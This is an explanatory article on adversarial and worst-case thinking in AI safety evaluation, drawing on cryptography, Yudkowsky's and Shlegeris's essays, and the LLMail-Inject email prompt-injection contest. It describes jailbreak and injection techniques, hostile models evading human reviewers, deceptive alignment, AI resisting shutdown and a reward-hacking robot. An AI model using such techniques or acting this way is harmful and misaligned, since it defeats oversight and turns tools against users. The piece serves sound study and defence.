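# Worst-case and adversarial assumptions in AI safety evaluation and red-teaming

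## What does it mean to assume an adversary?

Adversarial evaluation tests an AI system on the assumption that someone or something will search for ways to make it fail. The assumption comes from computer security and from cryptography, where designers have worked with it for well over a century. AI developers and government institutes now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and to agents, which are language models that can also act through software tools. People disagree about how well it fits these systems.

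An adversary is a person, program or AI system that searches for inputs or actions that make a system fail. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often accidental failures happen, such as bridge bolts cracking in cold winters. But a lock that can be opened with a bent piece of wire may give no trouble for years, until a burglar tries it. Records of tenants using their keys are almost no help in estimating that risk.

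Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, illustrated this way of thinking with a toy. Uncle Milton Industries sold ant farms without ants, and buyers sent in a card with their address to receive the ants by mail. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. The card works as intended when children fill it in honestly, and only someone who wonders what else could be written on it would notice the weakness. Schneier describes good engineering as making things work, and the security mindset as the habit of asking how to make them fail and which assumptions their safety depends on.

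Several readers objected in the essay's comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, made two points that matter for AI. He wrote that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals study failures that an intelligent opponent causes deliberately. He added that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, so in practice the engineer is often the better person to listen to.

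### Safety and security

Safety work protects against unintended harm, and security work protects against deliberate harm. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace this distinction through older industries. In aviation, maintenance standards belong to safety and reinforced cockpit doors to security, and the two fields have separate experts and rules. Qi and colleagues add that safety work usually protects the world from the system, while security work usually protects the system from malicious outsiders. The distinction is not always clear. People who provoke a chatbot into saying something vile out of curiosity or boredom are hardly attackers, but their inputs are hostile.

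AI work needs both words because a measure can reduce accidental harm and still fail against attackers. Developers commonly collect many examples of harmful requests and train a language model until it rarely complies with them. Qi and colleagues judge that this training reduces accidental harm but that determined attackers easily get around it. A developer who calls the model "safe" because of this training may therefore be right only about ordinary users.

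The vocabulary also has practical effects. The US National Science Foundation ran a funding programme for safe learning systems that expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. In the 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on a Meta language model, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of the five in a discussion of attacks on AI. In Chinese and Russian a single word covers both ideas (*anquan*, *bezopasnost*), so negotiators who agree to discuss "AI safety" may have different subjects in mind.

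### Average-case and worst-case risk

Let *f* be the system, *x* an input, and *L(f, x)* the loss, which is the amount of harm that results when the system receives *x*. Let *p(x)* be the input's share of ordinary use, and let *A* be the set of inputs that the adversary may use.

```
average-case risk:  R_avg(f)   = sum over all x of  p(x) · L(f, x)
worst-case risk:    R_worst(f) = maximum over x in A of  L(f, x)
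```

Average-case risk, R_avg, is the expected loss over ordinary inputs, with each input weighted by its frequency *p(x)*. Worst-case risk, R_worst, is the largest loss that any permitted input can cause. Its formula omits *p(x)* because an adversary who knows of a damaging input will send it no matter how rarely other people do. Lowering R_avg is ordinary statistical risk minimisation. Qi and colleagues describe lowering R_worst as a minimax game, in which the designer tries to minimise the maximum loss an opponent can inflict.

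The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. The numbers in the following table are invented. System A is a helpful chatbot with one hole in its refusal training. System B is a version of it that hedges and refuses too often but has no comparable hole.

| Input | Occurrences per million | Loss, system A | Loss, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 949,999 | 0 | 1 |
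| Ambiguous question | 50,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful request in a strange encoding | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| **Average-case risk** | | **0.101** | **1.15** |
| **Worst-case risk** | | **1,000** | **10** |

On average A is about eleven times better than B, but in the worst case it is a hundred times worse. The strange encoding contributes only 0.001 to A's average, so a test on a random sample of user requests would very probably miss it. If one request in a thousand comes from somebody who has found the encoding, A's expected loss rises from 0.101 to about 1.1, nearly all of it from that single input. The original average was correct for the requests it was computed from, but it no longer applies because the adversary has changed how often the encoding appears.

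Qi and colleagues note that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, can make the model more robust in the worst case but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

They also point out that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to it. An attacker without that control can keep trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with a probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one success in a million attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Cryptographers therefore define rarity more strictly. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, calls a probability negligible only if the event stays rare after any feasible number of repetitions. Guessing a random 100-bit key meets this standard, since a million guesses have less than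 one chance in a trillion trillion of finding it.

### What cryptographers assume about the attacker

A designer who plans for an attacker must decide how much the attacker knows. Auguste Kerckhoffs gave the classic answer in 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire*, which lists six requirements for military ciphers. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. This applied to the tables, codebooks and machines, but expressly not to the key, the short piece of information that the correspondents share and can change. Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army giving its codebook to many officers risks losing it whenever one of them goes into battle, even if no one is a traitor.

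Kerckhoffs's principle, in its general form, is that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows its design. Katz and Lindell give three reasons for it in their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*. A short key is easier to keep secret than a program, which insiders can leak and outsiders can reverse-engineer. An exposed key is also easier to replace. And many pairs of people can use the same program if each pair has its own key. Katz and Lindell go further than Kerckhoffs and want designs published, because a scheme deserves more confidence once outside experts have studied it and found no weakness.

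Kerckhoffs's principle applies to AI, but imperfectly. A filter that blocks requests containing certain words fails the test, since it protects only until somebody works out the list. A model's trained tendency to refuse is harder to classify, because it has no obvious equivalent of a key, a small secret that the developer could keep when everything else is known and replace after a leak.

Knowledge of the design is only one of the attacker's resources. In Katz and Lindell's general definition, a scheme is "secure if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Both the power and the break need careful definition. When Katz and Lindell ask students what secure encryption means, a common first answer is that no adversary can find the key. A program that ignores the key and prints the message in plain text would satisfy that definition. Students then suggest that no adversary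 can recover the message, but this would permit a scheme that reveals 90 per cent of it, perhaps including the salary in an otherwise standard employment contract. Cryptographers settled on requiring that the adversary cannot compute any function of the message from its encrypted form.

An adversary's power includes what it can do and how much computing it can use. The weakest attacker of an encryption scheme only intercepts encrypted messages, while a stronger one can also choose messages, have them encrypted, and study the results. A designer might require the scheme to withstand decades of work on a supercomputer.

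Cryptographers, however, assume nothing about the attacker's strategy. A scheme has to withstand any attack possible within the stated limits, so countering a list of known attacks is not enough. Goldreich's reason is that the adversary acts after the designer has finished, will look for attacks the designer did not envision, and will try to push the system's surroundings into "untypical" states.

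The assumed limits on an adversary can still be wrong. Katz and Lindell describe smart cards that used encryption schemes with valid security proofs. Attackers could recover the key by measuring how a card's power consumption fluctuated while it worked. The proofs covered only adversaries who could not take such measurements.

### Threat models, red teams and safeguards

Outside cryptography, such a set of limits is usually called a threat model. It states who the adversary is, what it wants, what it knows, what access it has and what resources it has. In the formula for worst-case risk, the threat model determines the set *A*. If users of the chatbot in the table could send only plain text, the strange encoding would no longer be in the set, and system A's worst-case risk would fall from 1,000 to 2. A worst-case assumption is therefore the premise that the most harmful possibility within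 a stated range will occur, however rare it would be by chance. Without a stated range, the assumption has no definite meaning, because one can always imagine an attacker strong enough to defeat anything.

People were already arguing over threat models in Kerckhoffs's day. Some authorities held that battlefield orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took the enemy that long to break was good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that the commander of a besieged town may send messages that must stay secret for much longer, and that once the enemy has broken one message, it can immediately read every later one in the same key. His opponents' approach was still legitimate. Katz and Lindell advise against always choosing the scheme that resists the strongest attack, because a weaker, more efficient one may be enough for the purpose.

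Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. It began in military war games, where a red team thought like the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan. Cybersecurity specialists later adopted it to simulate break-ins, and AI developers took it from them, as Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. Red teams can follow cryptographers in specifying what the attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. But red-teaming cannot provide a security proof like those in cryptography, because a red team can try only some of the possible attacks.

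Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also criticize this inheritance because testers who picture every threat as a hostile actor tend to overlook harms that need no attacker. They cite research in which language models assigned lower-prestige jobs to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. Harm of this kind belongs to the average case because it affects people who use the system normally, and testing only for break-ins can miss it.

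Red teams often attack safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Examples include refusal training and separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some critics think jailbreaks matter little because the bomb-making advice people have extracted with them is naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is a critical part of the system, so breaking it is a security failure regardless of how useful the resulting text is, and that developers will need it to hold on more powerful models. This is a good reason to study jailbreaks, but how much harm a particular jailbreak does has to be measured separately.

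In a prompt injection, an attacker turns the model against its user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which hidden instructions made Amazon's business assistant Q produce a link that would send the chat history to the attacker's server if the user clicked it. A threat model that lists only malicious users would omit this attack.

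### Three possible opponents

So far the adversary has been a human attacker with aims, skills and a budget. Cryptographers wrote their definitions with this opponent in mind, and a human red team can imitate it fairly directly. In debates about AI, "adversary" also refers to two other kinds of opponent.

One is a selection process without intent. Training changes a model in whatever direction raises its score, so it may produce an unwanted behaviour if that behaviour also raises the score. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that is meant to achieve an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it never finds any. This looks like someone exploiting a loophole, but no one involved wanted the room left dirty. Unlike an accident, such a process searches through many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well, but it doesn't make plans or aim to do harm as a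 burglar does.

The other adversary is the AI system itself. It becomes one if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and acts to prevent them from noticing or correcting this, for instance by learning to stop its operators from switching it off. The system being tested is then also the opponent, and it may behave well when it detects a test. If a thousand skilled people fail to defeat a filter, its developer has learned a good deal about human attackers, much less about what further training might select for, and very little about a model that has its own reasons not to attack the filter.

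## When is it reasonable to assume the worst?

How often a flaw causes trouble depends on how inputs reach the system. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) gives an extreme example. It is a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded that studies risks from advanced AI. Coral, a computer security professional, asks Amber, a philanthropist, to imagine a program that accepts one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 binary digits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. Suppose that a googol of them (10^100) make the program do something its designer did not intend, and that the program receives a billion inputs a second.

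```
share of inputs that misbehave   = 10^100 / 10^2,400              = 10^-2,300
inputs tried in the universe's
  whole age so far               ≈ 10^9 per s × 4 × 10^17 s       = 4 × 10^26
chance of hitting a bad input    ≈ 4 × 10^26 × 10^-2,300          = 4 × 10^-2,274
```

Random use will never produce a bad input, even though there are more of them than atoms in the observable universe. An attacker might find one in an afternoon by reading the code. Amber later gives the example of a programmer who forgets to check the length of an input. Anyone who notices this can write a string long enough to overwrite part of the computer's memory and make it run different code.

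Feedback also helps an attacker. Suppose a bad input needs all 1,000 of its bytes to be right, and the program responds slightly more slowly for each correct byte. The attacker can then find the bytes one at a time. Each has 256 possible values, so 256,000 tries are enough, which takes about a quarter of a millisecond at a billion tries a second. Without such clues the attacker has to guess blindly, and cryptographers choose random keys to force this. A search is therefore dangerous only when something about the system makes bad inputs easier to find.

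Amber concludes that the programmer is in a battle of wits with a clever enemy. Coral thinks this is almost right, but that the enemy matters less than the selection that systematically pushes the system towards unusual states. If no bad state exists, the enemy's intelligence makes no difference. In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant illustrates the effect without any malice, using random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that a single draw exceeds 4 is about 0.003 per cent, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly exceeds 4.

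Selection also magnifies small errors in the selection criterion. If we draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it may lie near either end. If we draw a million, it will almost certainly lie near 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If we measure from 0.501 instead, it will almost certainly lie near 0. An error of 0.002 in the criterion therefore has little effect under weak selection but reverses the result under strong selection.

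### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. He calls the easier one ordinary paranoia, which means imagining what attackers might do and blocking each attack. The harder skill is to notice which assumptions a defence depends on and to redesign the system so that it needs fewer of them.

His main example is a computer that checks passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will read the password file, so she hides it in a protected part of the disk and encrypts it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must store the key somewhere, and an attacker may steal that too. The better solution is a one-way hash, a function that turns a password into a string of characters and can't feasibly be reversed. The computer stores only the string. When a user logs in, it hashes what she types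 and compares the results. An attacker who reads the file can't log in with the strings in it, so the defence no longer depends on keeping the disk unreadable.

Coral asks why Amber would not encrypt the key too, and hide seven keys in seven places. Amber finds this silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the thefts are not independent. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of stealing each key and the thefts were independent, seven keys would reduce his chance of stealing them all to one in ten million. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that a bug lets him read the whole disk, his chance is at least 1 per cent however many keys there are. Every piece of special code written to hide a key could also contain such a bug.

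For the same reason, Yudkowsky wants one main defence that should hold by itself, rather than a series of defences that each might hold. In his illustration, somebody who knows no cryptography applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, confident that an enemy will not break them all. An intern at the US National Security Agency cracks the result in an afternoon. Yudkowsky accepts backups as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or give attackers more to attack. In his password example, the designer hashes the passwords and also blocks access to the password file in case the hash function turns out to be weak. She also mixes a random value into each password before hashing it, which slows down an attacker who gets the file and hopes that some users chose bad passwords.

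The intern is fictional, and the argument is weaker than the anecdote suggests. Layers multiply protection when they fail for unrelated reasons, so the case against many weak defences depends on how strongly their failures are correlated, which testers can often measure. The advice also assumes that a solid main defence exists, as cryptographers have for passwords. A designer without one must either rely on layers or not build the system.

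Removing assumptions also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of. Some companies used to send automated emails from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. Somebody registered it and began to receive the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A person with ordinary paranoia would have asked how likely anyone was to register the domain, and might reasonably have moved on to more urgent problems. Yudkowsky's designer would notice that she was assuming the replies went nowhere, and change the system so that it didn't matter where they went.

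Yudkowsky gives the same advice about AI. When someone told him that an AI system left running overnight was unlikely to improve itself very fast, he answered that the designers should not need to guess the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, if it passes a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the changes. It should also use only methods that its operators have approved, so that nobody has to notice a dangerous method and forbid it in time.

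As an exercise, he suggests writing down why one believes a system is secure, without using words like "enough" or "too hard" that presuppose the desired result. "Nobody can guess the password" then becomes two claims: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, making it as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Since 2^50 is about 1.1 × 10^15, an attacker who made all trillion guesses would have roughly one chance in 1,100 of finding a given password.

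The limit of a trillion guesses depends in turn on the beliefs that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. These figures allow about 780 billion guesses, which is below the limit, but they apply only to guesses made through the login page. An attacker who has stolen the file of hashes can test guesses on his own computer as fast as it will run. Yudkowsky says he is "wildly guessing" that the exercise teaches anything, but in this case it does help identify an unstated assumption that the attacker doesn't have the file.

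### When extra caution changes the outcome

In the follow-up dialogue, Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The founder, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security after the prototype works. When Amber worries that someone might trick the drones into handing out money, he says that of course the company won't program them to give money to just anyone.

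Coral considers the project hopeless. She says a company cannot add security at the end, because every part an attacker can reach has to be robust, and so does every part that interacts with those parts. As an optimistic minimum, she expects a secure version to take 50 per cent longer to develop, or two years longer, whichever is less. An outside adviser would not have the authority to insist on this.

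Amber replies that even raising the chance of success from 0 to 10 per cent would be valuable. Coral's answer is that effort tends to multiply the odds of success, and does not add percentage points. If tactful advice made the odds five times better, they might go from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0 per cent. The relation between log-odds and probability is the logistic curve of the title:

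```
p = 1 / (1 + e^-x)         x = natural logarithm of the odds of success
slope of the curve at p = p · (1 − p), largest at p = 0.5
```

The next table applies the same fivefold improvement in the odds to four different projects.

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

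Coral herself says that a project with a 15 per cent chance would be worth helping. So whether to give up on Mr Topaz depends almost entirely on the million-to-one estimate, and the dialogue gives no data for it beyond Coral's judgement of people like him.

She also accepts that carelessness is sometimes the right choice. If software is not connected to the internet, handles no money or valuable data and cannot injure anyone, its developers may do better to fix bugs as they appear. One reader, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, extended this to banks, which accept some fraud losses each year rather than adopt the more elaborate precautions that security experts recommend. This is sensible if the losses stay within known limits, but not if a single breach could ruin the bank.

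### Six reasons for pessimism

The dialogues present worst-case thinking as a single skill. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists six reasons people adopt it, which he thinks they often confuse. Distinguishing them matters because evidence that refutes one may have no bearing on another. For example, the objection that a scenario is far-fetched is not necessarily a reason to stop preparing for it.

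The most familiar reason to assume the worst is that something is optimising against you. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking the actions proposed by an AI system whose aims conflict with theirs. He expects the system to find a harmful action that they miss. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be so harmful, the system is looking for exactly those. Anyone who rejects this reason must show that nothing is selecting for harmful actions, that no such action exists, or that the opponent could not find one.

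A bad outcome may also be likely because most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris cites the claim in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, that more paths lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while pursuing different aims. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. It isn't an adversary picking out bad models, so if half of the models it might produce were aligned, Shlegeris says, humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving.

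This reason for assuming the worst would no longer hold if we had evidence about what training actually produces. Listing more kinds of bad model than good ones only weakly supports it, since training may produce some kinds far more easily than others. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the inference from such counts entirely in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

Cryptographers assume the worst for a different reason. When they invented public-key cryptography, they assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They did not believe this was usually true, but they wanted a method that would work whether or not anyone was listening. If no such method existed, they would have learned that people needed another way to keep eavesdroppers out. Similarly, researchers developing one kind of adversarial training assume they have no tools for interpreting a model's internal workings.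 They expect to have some, but want a method that does not depend on them.

This reason still holds if the assumed case is rare. To rebut it, one would have to show that the pessimistic version of the problem is impossible to solve, or that solving it doesn't help in easier cases. A worst-case guarantee does limit the average loss, which can't exceed the worst loss. But the system with the better guarantee may still be the worse choice. The overcautious chatbot in the earlier table had a lower worst-case loss, and its average loss was eleven times higher.

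Researchers may also work on bad cases because their work could make more difference there. Shlegeris applies the logistic curve to the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. On this curve, a given amount of progress reduces the risk most when the risk is 50 per cent, and about 25 times less when it is 1 or 99 per cent. Researchers who expect a low risk therefore often study scenarios that are worse than they expect, while those who expect a high risk should study scenarios that are better than they expect.

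This calculation also needs the probability of each scenario. Suppose a researcher gives a 5 per cent chance to a dangerous world, where the risk is 50 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance to a mild one, where it is 1 per cent. Multiplying each slope by its probability gives 0.0125 for the dangerous world and 0.0094 for the mild one, so the dangerous world deserves slightly more attention. If she gives the dangerous world only a 1 per cent chance, the mild world's result is nearly four times as large. The reason for focusing on the dangerous world also fails if her work would not improve the odds there, or if enough other people are already working on it.

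Pessimists who follow this advice also risk relying on too many improbable assumptions. In the drone dialogue, Amber proposes to plan as if everything Coral says were false, since otherwise she can't win. Coral replies that someone might get away with this once in a lifetime, but that the odds fall quickly with each improbable assumption. A plan that needs five independent pieces of luck, each with a one-in-five chance, will work about once in 3,000 tries.

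Shlegeris also considers plans that could fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. He does not think it very likely that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI system's training data and poison the data, but he guesses that about a hundred other scenarios are as plausible. If each of a hundred independent failures has a probability of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 per cent. He calls trying to prevent all such failures "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. Since he already agrees that each scenario is improbable, a good answer would show that their combined probability is small, or that people could notice and repair most of the failures in time.

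The last reason came from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who pointed out that people's plans tend to be too optimistic. This is the planning fallacy, familiar from building projects that finish late and over budget. This reason would not apply if the same planners had made many similar forecasts and things had gone badly no more often than they predicted. Even without such a record, the planning fallacy only justifies expecting somewhat worse results than the plan predicts, not the worst possible result.

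### Existence and frequency

Shlegeris wrote his list after he caught himself confusing two of these reasons. Against an optimiser, it matters whether a flaw exists at all, whereas in an undirected process it matters how common the flaw is.

Suppose an AI system can propose a million plans, and 100 of them would do serious harm and get past human reviewers. The reviewers then learn to catch 90 of the 100. If the system picks a plan at random, the chance of harm falls from 0.01 per cent to 0.001 per cent. If the system is hostile and can examine all million plans, it picks one of the ten that the reviewers still miss, so the chance of harm doesn't fall.

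Many real opponents fall between these extremes. The table shows the chance of harm if the system examines a given number of randomly chosen plans and proposes a harmful one whenever it finds one that will get through.

| Plans examined | Chance of harm with 100 flaws | Chance of harm with 10 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

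Shlegeris says that removing some but not all of the strategies available to a hostile AI is hardly progress. That is true in the bottom row of the table, but against an opponent that can examine only a thousand plans, removing 90 per cent of the flaws still removes almost 90 per cent of the risk. The argument from existence therefore needs evidence about how well the opponent can search. A capable opponent will do better than the table shows because it won't examine plans at random.

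The risk from a training method depends on how likely it is to produce a dangerous model. Shlegeris describes a confusion in which a researcher finds that some conceivable model would pass every test in training and then turn on its developers, and concludes from this alone that the method is unsafe. Gradient descent does not search for such models. If only 100 of a million equally likely models would behave this way, training will produce one of them about once in 10,000 runs, and halving their number halves the risk.

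The assumption that all models are equally likely is a strong one, however. Garrabrant's random numbers show that selection can make rare things common without hostile intent, and training selects for high scores. Suppose that being dangerous helps a model score well, so that training is a thousand times as likely to produce any one of the 100 dangerous models as any one of the others. The chance of getting a dangerous model then rises from 0.01 per cent to about 9 per cent. The relevant frequency is how often training produces dangerous models, which may be very different from their share of all possible models. Because this is still a question about frequency, nobody has to prove that dangerous models are impossible, and a change that makes them rarer is useful.

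The two kinds of reasoning can apply to the same system at different times. If training produces a hostile model, that model then searches for ways past its reviewers. If one training run in 10,000 produces a hostile model, and such a model nearly always gets past the reviewers, the overall risk is about 0.01 per cent. Developers can halve that risk by making hostile models half as common. Halving the number of plans that the reviewers miss would hardly change it, unless there are already so few that the model might fail to find one.

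### What to believe and what to work on

Mary Phuong, who discussed the list with Shlegeris, proposed dividing it into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to focus on the cases where they do. Evidence of an optimising opponent, or that most outcomes are bad, is a reason for belief. The planning fallacy is a weaker one. The cryptographer's wish for general solutions and the search for the greatest impact are only reasons for focus. Murphyjitsu involves both, because working on individually unlikely scenarios is justified only if one believes the total risk is substantial.

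People go wrong when they confuse reasons for working from an assumption with reasons for believing it. An engineer may reasonably assume that every user is an attacker in order to design a robust filter, but she would be wrong to report that every user is one. Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010) criticises the habit of imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain, partly because this considers only one side of the trade-off. The opposite mistake is to refuse to study an attack because it is improbable, when the study might produce a defence that also works against likelier attacks.

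One later reviewer of Shlegeris's post complained that it "reads like a list of things with no clear through-line". The reviewer thought the planning fallacy looked tacked on and the section on differences merely supplied replies for someone accused of being far-fetched. Another reader said the post had convinced them that they were muddled about the subject and had given them a good framework for thinking about it. The complaint about the list is fair, because no single principle generates all six reasons, and Phuong's questions sort them without explaining why there should be these six. But the differences between the reasons are substantive. In the example of the million plans, catching 90 of the 100 flaws cuts the risk tenfold if the system chooses a plan at random, but doesn't reduce it at all if the system can search every plan. A developer can't work out which case applies just by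 being cautious.

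## How is an AI red-team exercise designed?

A red team can't try every attack, so its results depend partly on which ones it tries. The organisers influence this before the attacks begin by deciding what claim to test, whom to recruit, what to tell the recruits and when to stop.

A good example is an email assistant, a language model that reads a user's messages, summarises them and can send new ones. Anyone who knows the user's address can send the model text, which exposes it to prompt injection. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated assistant of this kind in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025.

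### The claim and the threat model

Organisers need a claim that a successful attack would refute. "The assistant is secure" is too vague, because people could argue afterwards about whether a failure counts. A better claim is that nobody can make the assistant send an unrequested message just by emailing its user. The contest tested a version of this. On three of its four levels, the attacker had to make the assistant send a particular word to a particular address. On the hardest level, the attacker had to make it send out a profit forecast contained in another email in the mailbox. Making the assistant give its user a false summary would not have scored, so the contest provides no evidence about that threat.

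Under the threat model, attackers could send one email per attempt. They knew how each defence worked, how the assistant chose which emails to read, and what counted as success. They did not know the assistant's standing instructions, the exact markers that separated emails from the user's request, or the name of the tool for sending messages. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, since the organisers disclosed the design and kept secret only small items that a defender can easily change.

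Attackers could not see the assistant's answers either, but the organisers told them which conditions each attempt had met and did not penalise failed attempts. Such feedback makes a search much easier, as it did for the attacker who found a thousand bytes one at a time, and a real outsider rarely gets it. In this respect the contest's attackers were stronger than those most email users face. Abdelnabi and colleagues chose this deliberately to study motivated and knowledgeable attackers.

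### Levels of access

A tester with full access can inspect the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. She can calculate how changing any part of the input would affect the probability of a harmful answer. She can also train the model further, as evaluators do to estimate the most harm it could enable. A tester with the least access can only send inputs and read the answers. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) calls attacks with these two levels of access open-box and closed-box, respectively.

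Some services report, along with the model's answer, the probability that the model gave to each word it might have written. Suppose a model refuses two versions of a harmful request, but the probability of an answer beginning with agreement is 0.1 per cent for one and 2 per cent for the other. A tester who sees these probabilities knows which version to develop, which she couldn't tell from the refusals alone. She can also detect a rare answer without sampling thousands of times, although a model that begins by agreeing may still refuse later in the same reply.

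| Access | What a successful attack shows | What a failed search shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to internals | A weakness exists, but outsiders may be unable to find it | Fairly strong evidence of robustness, if the search was competent |
| Outputs with probabilities | Any user who receives probabilities might find the same attack | Weaker evidence, since someone with the weights could search better |
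| Outputs only | An ordinary user might find the same attack | Little about attackers who have more access |

Organisers don't have to give testers exactly the access that an attacker would have. If testers have two weeks and attackers have years, extra access can partly make up for the difference. Attackers without that access may also be able to exploit the weaknesses that testers find with it. Dheekonda and colleagues cite work by Zou and colleagues (2023), who used the internals of some models to calculate attack strings that worked on other model families. If a developer publishes a model's weights, every attacker has full access from the start.

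### The version under test

Organisers must also choose whether to test the model alone or the whole product, including its filters and other safeguards. Testing the model alone shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, while testing the product shows what an attacker faces today. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for focusing on models and neglecting the larger systems that contain them.

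In the contest's first round, the organisers combined two language models, five defensive set-ups and four reading tasks to make 40 versions of the assistant. In the easiest task, the assistant summarised two emails, one of them the attacker's. In the two hardest, it searched the mailbox for a topic, and the model read the attacker's email only if it ranked among the ten most relevant. One defence marked all email text as data that the model should not obey. Another was a commercial classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions. A third used a second language model to look for them, and a fourth examined the first model's internal activity for signs that it had drifted from the user's task. The fifth set-up used all of these together.

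The organisers also adjusted each classifier so that it flagged fewer than 5 per cent of the harmless emails in their test data. Without a limit like this, a classifier that flagged every email would have been unbeatable.

Testing the parts separately helps show whether they fail together. In the contest, emails that the defences caught had triggered the sending tool considerably more often than those that got past them. This is probably because emails that plainly commanded the model were easier to detect, while well-disguised ones often failed to make it act. Combining the defences significantly reduced the attacks' success, so their failures seem to have differed enough for layering to help.

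### Who attacks

Early exercises relied mostly on people. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid online crowdworkers to chat with a language model and make it "behave badly". In the same year, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions that would provoke another. In 2023 visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference attacked chatbots from several companies in a public exercise. Practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as the turning point for interest in red-teaming. Automation has since become common. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers and 190 used automated ones.

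Experts can recognise failures that others would miss, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer, but they are expensive. In one of the exercises reviewed, cybersecurity professionals received $2,000 for ten hours' work, while participants in a Korean exercise on stereotypes received $38. The Korean participants had expertise too, since the organisers chose people who had experienced the stereotypes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most company red-teamers know little about linguistics, history, law or ethics. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that in-house teams may know too much about the test, rely on the developer's own categories of harm, and have too little variety among their members. It recommends public exercises and outside testers.

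A crowd's main advantage is variety. The email contest produced 208,095 distinct attacks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted them by wording into 500 groups, even the 20 largest contained only 1,000 to 3,000 attacks each. Some attackers imitated the markers that open a user's turn, some wrote in several languages, and others disguised their instructions as ordinary office correspondence. Prizes and a live leaderboard encouraged participants to work on the harder versions. A crowd this size would be difficult to assemble for every new product release.

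Automated attackers are cheap to rerun and can make far more attempts than a person, but a single attacking model may keep trying variations of the same few ideas. Human attacks can supply new ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to extract 12 families of techniques from successful attacks in the second round, and then to write 500 new attacks based on them. Ninety of the new attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2.

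### What the testers are told

Designers usually give human red-teamers a goal and often set limits, such as a ban on deleting data. They often tell an attacking model that it has no ethical or legal constraints, because it might otherwise refuse to attack. Instructions to models vary greatly in length and detail. Perez and colleagues gave their question-writing model little more than the start of a numbered list, while some later methods use instructions of more than 500 words.

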